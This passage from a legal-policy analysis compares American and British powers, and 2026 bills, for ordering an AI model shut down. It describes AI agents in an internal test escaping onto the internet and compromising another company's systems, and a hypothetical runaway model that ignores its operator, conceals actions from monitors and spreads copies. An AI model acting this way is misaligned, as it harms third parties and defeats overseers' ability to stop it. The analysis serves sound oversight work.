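| **A whole network** | Same powers, used on a larger scale | Possible through directions to each provider, naming the networks and services |

In the American version of the test case, the President's clearest power is one of the least useful, because it could cut off mobile phones across a region while leaving the model connected by fibre. A British minister could target the model much more directly and harm fewer bystanders.

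Neither section covers the electricity supply, because a power company does not provide communications merely by supplying a data centre. The data centre's owner can switch off the power without an order, and in the test case the developer would probably ask it to. Legal authority to order a shutdown matters most if the owner refuses or fears being sued by its other customers.

### How fast an order could work

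The paperwork need not take long under either law, although Ofcom would have to write a separate direction for each provider. A willing company can also respond quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Finding out which machines to disconnect could take longer. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A government that had to act during those four days would not have known which data centre to close.

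Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. When the system was an agent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it, while in cases such as fraud and deepfakes they more often lacked the legal authority. The results depend on which incidents people reported and how the models classified them, but they suggest that a new legal power would not be enough without equipment and staff able to carry out the order.

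Disconnecting the model also would not undo what it had already done. Perez points out that other computers may still carry out instructions they have received, and that messages and payments already sent remain in effect. The program that directs an agent may also run on another company's server, which an order about the model's data centre would not cover. In the test case, officials would have to look for unfinished tasks elsewhere after both buildings were offline.

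### The site abroad and copies elsewhere

Neither government could use these laws to close the third data centre. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and nothing in section 706 clearly extends the closure power to foreign buildings. Section 132 suspends a right that exists only under British law. Either government could directly do no more than stop traffic from the foreign site at domestic internet providers or at the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Closing a landing station would also cut off everyone else using that cable.

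The government could ask the other country for help, or ask the companies involved to act voluntarily. Perez describes how antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. The group could not compel anyone to take part, and one participant recalled that members would have quit if it had tried. Such cooperation can work, but nobody can be sure it will take effect within hours.

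Copies are a more serious problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to other machines such as personal computers. A closure order has to specify what to close, so if officials did not know where the copies were, they could only shut down whole networks and accept the damage. Even then, copies already on disconnected machines would keep running.

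An early order against the fibre link and the outside connections would therefore be more useful than a much wider order a day later. Section 132 could support an early order, but Section 706 could do so only if there was already a threat of war.

### Emergency calls

The radio power would do the most harm to people who need an ambulance or the police. Most US emergency calls come from mobile phones, and FirstNet, the national network for American emergency workers, runs largely on AT&T's mobile equipment. A phone that loses its own network can often make an emergency call over another company's, so shutting down one operator's network is much less dangerous than shutting down every mast in an area.

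British landlines increasingly depend on broadband, as phone companies retire the old telephone network. If Ofcom suspended a large internet provider, some customers could lose their home phone as well as the internet, and would need a mobile to call 999. Ofcom could reduce this risk by restricting the provider instead of suspending it, and exempting emergency calls. Section 706 does not require the President to protect emergency calls either, but the President could leave selected stations open, as Truman planned to do with CONELRAD.

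Isolating the two data centres would be safer than closing a network, but it could still interrupt an ambulance service whose dispatch software ran in one of them. Officials would have to check for such services before cutting the cables. An order limited to the developer's own machines would avoid most of this risk, which is another reason it matters whether either law covers the data centre itself and not just its connections.

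### The export controls used in June 2026

The American government has other powers that might apply to an AI company, but it has used only export control to take a leading model offline. The government did not publish its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but none was as broad as the Anthropic order.

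It is unclear whether the law allowed the order. Rozenshtein explains that a model's weights are the easiest thing to treat as an export, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised legal questions about whether the government can decide who uses an AI system.

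Anthropic did not ask a court to answer these questions. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company worked with the government, which let a small group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

In the test case, export controls might stop the developer from sending the model's weights to the site abroad, but they would not stop the model from running at home. A company that could check its users' nationality could have obeyed the June order and kept serving Americans. A model acting on its own could also keep running without any users.

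### The Defense Production Act and the economic powers law

Bullock and colleagues thought two other laws were more promising than section 706. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies put government contracts for that purpose first. Congress has defined national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The President can use these powers without declaring an emergency.

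Other writers had already suggested using the Act to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. In the test case, the government could order all the computing capacity the model was using. The owner of the data centre would have to supply it, and the developer would lose the machines. The Act also protects companies from being sued for obeying an order, which section 706 does not do for closures.

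This plan's weakness is that the government would be ordering computing power it did not want. Critics of President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the Act to collect safety information, argued that the Act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues rejected that argument because safety testing is part of making a product. Their answer would not help a government that only wanted to switch something off. Presidents have also rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War. The 2019 renewal of the Act ran only until September 2025, so a President could use these powers now only if Congress has extended them.

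The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court considered in the tariff case, lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. In the test case, the threat comes from a company's own model in American data centres. The President might be able to block payments or services to the site abroad if the threat came mainly from there, but the two domestic sites would stay open.

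The Act also exempts personal communications and informational materials. Bullock and colleagues thought it was unclear whether a company sending model weights overseas could rely on those exemptions.

| | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A need related to national defence, broadly defined | A declared emergency over a threat from wholly or largely outside the United States |
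| **Possible use in the test case** | Take up the computing capacity that the model needs | Block dealings with the site abroad |
| **Main obstacle** | Congress wrote it to increase production; powers were due to expire in September 2025 | The threat began at home |
| **Maximum criminal penalty** | $10,000 fine and a year in prison | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison |

The economic powers law has stronger penalties and a much longer record of use, but it would be useful mainly against a foreign company or attacker. The Defense Production Act, if it is still in force, suits the test case better because the government can use it on the computers themselves in peacetime. A company that resisted would argue that the government was using a purchase order to shut down a system, and it would have a good chance of persuading a judge.

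## Laws written for AI shutdown, 2026

No existing American law clearly lets the government order a company to switch off its AI model in peacetime. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives to create that power (Lieu, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones each tried to add a shutdown power to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. All three drafts name AI systems, so their use would not depend on whether a server counts as a wire facility or an associated facility. But they require more evidence of danger than section 132 does, and they do not cover some systems that a government might want to stop.

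### Which companies the American bill covers

The bill gives its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one
- it makes the system available to others, for instance through an API
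- with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year

The bill covers any system whose developer used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US market prices for cloud computing. It exempts anyone who runs or supplies such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

These thresholds would include the largest AI companies and spare almost everyone else. The revenue condition may not cover new models, though, because it counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If that phrase means the particular model, a company's newest and most capable system could be outside the law for months because it had no revenue the year before. If it means the company's large AI systems in general, an established developer would be covered from the day it releases a new model. The wording allows either reading, though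 the second makes much more sense.

The law probably also does not cover a developer that keeps a model for its own staff, because the developer has not made that model available to anyone else. As cloud prices fall, it takes more computing to reach the $100 million threshold, so a later model could fall below it with the same amount of computing, without being any safer.

The Secretary could fix some of these problems, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. The department must consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, and how companies make their model weights available. A later Secretary might therefore raise or lower the dollar figures substantially.

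### An incident that "has occurred"

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
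- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

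The words "has occurred" do not always force the Secretary to wait for a disaster, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. If a model hides what it is doing from its monitors, the Secretary already has grounds for an order, even if nobody has suffered. The runaway model in the earlier test case, which ignored its operator and disabled outside computers, would qualify at once.

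The bill handles misuse by people much less well. Suppose intelligence officials learn that a criminal group is about to use a commercial model to attack hospitals. The model conceals nothing and follows the group's instructions. Officials could argue that this is loss of control because the developer never intended the attack, but all the bill's examples involve a system that has escaped its controls. They might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, do not require an incident.

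The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions) "or other structured testing". Without that exclusion, a company would risk a shutdown order every time its safety researchers found a problem. But OpenAI could have argued that its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was part of a test. The government would answer that an attack on another company's computers is outside any controlled environment. The government's argument is better, though a court would have to decide, because the bill defines red-teaming but not "structured testing".

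### Building the switch in advance

Unlike section 706 and section 132, Lieu's bill would require companies to prepare for an order. Within 90 days the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off all its users, cut off a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

This may be the most useful part of the bill, because a legal power achieves little if people lack the technical means to stop the system. Perez often found that they lacked those means with agents.

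The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses for when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. A company might slow the system down, reduce the computing power it can use, disable one capability, or move customers to an older version. The department must weigh the risk that such a step would disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering these measures, it could decide not to require them.

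The company could use its own safeguards in response to a credible risk, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after one of the four events had taken place, even if the company had seen the warning signs and done nothing.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is very slow for a law about emergencies. The Secretary cannot determine that an incident has occurred without knowing about it, and a model that has escaped its operator's control can do a great deal in that time. The British cyber security bill would require the organisations it regulates to send a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

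### From the order to the court

The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company could therefore argue that suspending a few accounts would have been enough, an argument not available under section 706. However, the test compares the order with the incident and does not mention harm to customers. The department must consider critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders.

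A company that receives an order must also, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and the records of what the system did, tell users as far as it can how the order affects them, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report and no end date for the order.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. The text does not require it to ask for reconsideration first, so it could immediately ask the court to suspend the order.

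The bill does not set a standard of proof. Under ordinary administrative law, the court would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given a reasonable explanation. It would also decide for itself what the statute's words mean. This review is far more demanding than the one a President would face under section 706.

Judges would find some of the bill's terms hard to apply. To prove concealment of an "intention", government lawyers would have to persuade them that a model had one. Concealed actions would be easier to prove, because they leave traces in the records that the company must preserve.

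Because the order is addressed to the company, an American developer would have to stop its model in its foreign data centres as well, whereas section 706 covers only facilities in the United States. But an order to a developer that has lost control of its model may have no effect, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over building owners or network companies unless they also run a covered system.

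### What disobedience would cost

Disobeying an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other breaches, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, the maximum is $2 million a day. The Secretary must consider factors including the company's past conduct and good faith, and can ask the Attorney General to go to court.

The higher penalty would be crushing for the smallest company the bill covers, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could in theory pay the penalty and stay online, though a court order obtained by the Attorney General would be harder to ignore.

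The penalties would also come late, because the company is entitled to notice and a hearing first. Under the bill, a failure caused by "a technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Lieu may have wanted to protect companies from punishment for small mistakes, but a separate phrase about minor violations already does that. As drafted, a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could have 30 days after discovering the failure to fix it and pay no penalty.

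The bill sets no prison sentences for executives. It also offers no compensation to a company that has to stop, and no protection if its customers sue, as one of Anthropic's customers did after the June 2026 shutdown.

### Sobel's "last-resort" powers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the regulations that require essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, to protect their computer systems. It would also extend those regulations to data centres. Ministers introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, and MPs completed their first consideration of it on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

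*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) sets out new clause 12 (NC12), which Sobel drafted for that last debate. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, seven of them Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The clause would allow regulations to give a Secretary of State power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre runs for a substantial number of people in Britain or for essential services.

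NC12 provides only that regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked the idea could accept the clause and never write the regulations.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of relevant computer systems has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe. Examples of catastrophe include large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

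This threshold is higher than that of section 132, which covers "any" threat to public safety. NC12 also requires an existing compromise, although the catastrophe can still lie in the future. If a model was teaching people to make a dangerous virus but had not interfered with any computer, NC12 would not apply, however many lives were at stake. A minister could at least try to use section 132 on public health grounds.

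In the test case, a British minister would have to show that the Bill covers the damaged computers and that much worse was reasonably likely to follow. A few disabled office machines would probably not be enough, but they would be if the model had reached a hospital network or the electricity grid.

### Drills, locked doors and the High Court

NC12 focuses more on preparation than Lieu's bill does. The regulations would have to make data centres install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure channel for sending orders, and hold regular emergency exercises. A data centre could not reopen after a shutdown until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

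The exercises matter because they would teach staff, before an attack, how to disconnect one customer's machines without harming the rest.

The benefits of the secure channel come with more risk, because anyone who broke into it, or convincingly impersonated the minister, could shut down a large part of the British economy. American officials had a similar fear about SOP 303, the procedure for cutting off mobile phones.

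Unlike section 132, Sobel's clause would also permit regulations that allow officials to close premises, turn systems off and take any other action necessary to control the risk. If a building's owner refused to cooperate, officials would not have to wait for a court to order the cables disconnected.

This part is oddly drafted. Officials could use these powers if they reasonably believed that someone had committed an offence, was committing one or might be about to. The offence is breaking the rules on preparation. The clause does not expressly make it an offence to refuse the shutdown direction itself, though regulations could presumably make it one. It also sets no penalty.

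Officials who used these powers would have to give written reasons and tell the company that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements. It could also order compensation, which neither of the older laws clearly offers to a company that is shut down. The application procedure covers these enforcement steps, so a company challenging the minister's original direction would probably have to use ordinary judicial review.

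Within seven days of a direction, the minister would also have to lay a report before Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. This is a weaker check than the one in Eshoo's 2020 bill, because neither House could cancel the direction by voting against it.

### The version in the Lords

MPs did not add New Clause 12 to the Bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that they voted on three amendments on 16 June. By 255 votes to 77, they rejected one that called for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology. The Bill had no AI shutdown power when it reached the House of Lords the next day, so Clement-Jones had to propose a new one. His text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August. Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding supported his amendment.

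He kept Sobel's trigger, report to Parliament, drills and right to go to the High Court almost unchanged, but he added AI providers to those with duties. An AI provider is anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale in Britain, which could include an American company with no British data centre. He also set a penalty of up to two years in prison, a fine or both for failing to prepare.

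Under Sobel's text, an emergency must involve a system that is available to many people or to essential services. Under Clement-Jones's amendment, it can involve any AI system "operating from data centres", so a minister could close a data centre because of an unreleased model inside it. In this respect, his amendment covers more than Lieu's bill.

The new penalty subsection shifted the numbering of the later subsections by one, and nobody corrected the cross-references. As written, the duty to tell a company about the High Court applies when someone uses the subsection on prison sentences. Parliamentary drafters would have fixed this if ministers had accepted the idea.

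Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require a company to suspend or restrict one that failed. These powers would apply when a system's capabilities posed a "material risk" to the computers behind essential activities. The institute could act before any incident, which makes this the 2026 proposal best suited to preventing an emergency. It would be slow to start because the institute would have to write the standards first.

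In another amendment, Kidron and Clement-Jones asked whether the Bill covered generative AI models at all, and proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its list of digital services. That two peers who had studied the Bill closely needed to ask suggests it was written with little thought of AI.

### The government says no

By early September, peers were publicly calling for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government rejected the proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the reason was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would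 do little if the same system remained available, or was developed, elsewhere.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch. A model in Virginia or Singapore could attack a British hospital, and closing every data centre in Britain would not stop it. Clement-Jones's version covers foreign providers, but it would still depend on them choosing to obey. The headline of Hale's (2026) report on the refusal, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, made the same point about systems built in the United States.

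It is a weaker argument against having the power. The government was answering a proposal to block access, but both amendments were mainly about shutting down machines. Sobel's explanatory note describes an emergency caused by AI that a data centre uses or deploys. If the machines attacking a hospital are in a British building, another copy in Virginia makes no difference to the hospital unless that copy is also doing damage. A supporter could add that a power limited to Britain can still be useful, as the British fire service is.

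How much this matters depends on how much advanced AI runs in Britain. If almost all of it runs abroad, ministers would be imposing drills and equipment on British data centres for an emergency that will probably start elsewhere. The share running in Britain is likely to rise if the government gets the data centres it wants, and companies could install the equipment more cheaply during construction.

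The "half the problem" in Kelly's headline is British firms' reliance on foreign technology. A British switch does not help with that, and an American one could make it worse, because an order under Lieu's bill could deprive a British company of a model it relied on. That company would have no right to D.C. Circuit review, which the bill gives only to the company that receives the order.

### What ministers proposed instead

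A month later Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, set out the government's plans in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He accepted much of what the supporters of a switch had said. He wrote that AI agents could increasingly act on their own, that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which they exceeded their instructions, and that it could not leave the risks to the companies alone.

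His remedies were mostly about gathering information and strengthening defences. The AI Security Institute would keep testing new models before release. Government teams had used AI to find and address 1,352 software weaknesses in 18 participating departments, and would extend that work. Officials from the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering how to use the Bill to make companies report near misses.

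Narayan said that in such an incident the government must be able to "contain the risks". He proposed no power to order a shutdown, and did not mention section 132 or any other existing power that ministers might use. An incident team can contain many risks if the company cooperates. If the company refuses, or a building's owner fears being sued, officials need a legal order, and the plan does not specify which law would authorise it. The most likely are section 132 and the Civil Contingencies Act, though there are doubts about whether section 132 covers a data centre.

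The omission does not prove that ministers think section 132 is useless against AI, because a statement about new plans need not list old powers. Whatever ministers think, a court would interpret section 132 from the words Parliament passed in 2003 and later amended, not from a press comment or a minister's silence in 2026.

On 19 October the government followed the statement with an amendment to the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and consultation to come later. Smith (2026), however, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the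 world and test their systems.

Both descriptions can be right, since wide powers can serve a mild purpose. Neither describes a power to switch anything off, but inspection could make a shutdown easier to carry out and to defend in court. A minister who already knew which systems ran where would have a better chance of meeting section 132's test of reasonable grounds.

### Directions that come close to a switch

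In August, before they rejected the kill switch, ministers had also proposed a stronger power, "vendor-related directions", which attracted less attention. These would extend the approach that ministers used against Huawei in telecoms to other essential services. Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed them for the government in the Lords, and they appear in the same UK Parliament list as Clement-Jones's amendment.

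A minister could give such a direction if an organisation's use of another company's goods or services created a risk to national security, and the direction was necessary and proportionate. It could require the organisation "to do, or not to do, a particular thing", the same words that made section 94 of the 1984 Act so broad. It could prohibit the use of a product or require its removal, wherever the supplier was based. The minister would have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, as far as practicable, but could skip this or keep the direction secret on national security grounds.

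A minister could use this power to order energy companies and hospitals to stop using a particular AI service. That would protect them if the danger came from their own reliance on the model, but the model would keep running and could still attack them from outside.

Clause 43 of the Bill might let a minister direct the operator of a large data centre to disconnect a dangerous customer. It allows directions to organisations that the Bill regulates, including these operators, when their computer systems are involved in a risk to national security. If so, the government has rejected a purpose-built power while asking Parliament for a general one that could achieve part of the same result, without the drills or the debate in each House that the amendments would have required.

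The general power does not depend on a definition of AI that may soon be out of date, and it covers dangers that nobody has thought of. But it applies only to national security, whereas section 132 also covers public safety and public health. A data centre that had never practised a shutdown might also carry one out badly.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The British Bill is close to becoming law. On 16 November a House of Lords committee said it fell short of the security standards the country needed and the government "appears complacent" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Both Houses must agree on the Bill's full text before it can become an Act.

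The bill is very unlikely to include a power to shut down AI. Ministers have opposed one since September, and their majority in the Commons can remove anything the Lords insert. Burnham has instead emphasised international agreement. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. This is at least consistent with the reason for refusing a shutdown power, because only an agreement between countries could deal with a model that runs abroad, but it does not help a minister who has to act before such an agreement exists.

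In the United States, Lieu's bill will expire if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Lieu or another member could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

If the bill fails, a company shut down under section 706 might argue that Congress had considered a power over AI systems and rejected it. *Youngstown* gives that argument some support, but in that case Congress had debated the power and voted it down. Courts give little weight to a bill that ran out of time, since members may have had many reasons for not reaching it. The government could also argue that the bill would not have changed section 706.

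The table compares the proposals with the two older laws.

| | Section 706 | Section 132 | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel and Clement-Jones amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | For wires, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, almost any proclaimed emergency | A threat to public safety or public health, or the interests of national security | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | An AI-related compromise of computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk |
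| **Standard of proof** | President "deems" closure necessary | Reasonable grounds for believing the step necessary | Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe there is an emergency |
| **Target** | Wire facilities, radio stations and some other devices | Providers of networks, services and associated facilities, through Ofcom | Large AI companies that offer their systems to others | Data centres and widely used AI systems; Clement-Jones adds duties for AI providers |
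| **Graduated measures** | Rule changes, takeover or closure, with no duty to choose the mildest | Restriction or suspension | From suspending one account to full shutdown, in proportion to the incident | Shutdown of one system or a whole data centre |
| **Review** | No appeal in the section; courts can decide what it covers | Comments to Ofcom afterwards; tribunal or judicial review | Reconsideration by the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | High Court for enforcement action; report to Parliament within seven days |
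| **Penalty** | $5,000 for a company, or at least $200,000 as the maximum under general sentencing law; up to a year in prison for an individual, or 20 with intent to harm the country | Unlimited fine | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | Sobel sets none; Clement-Jones sets up to two years in prison, a fine or both |
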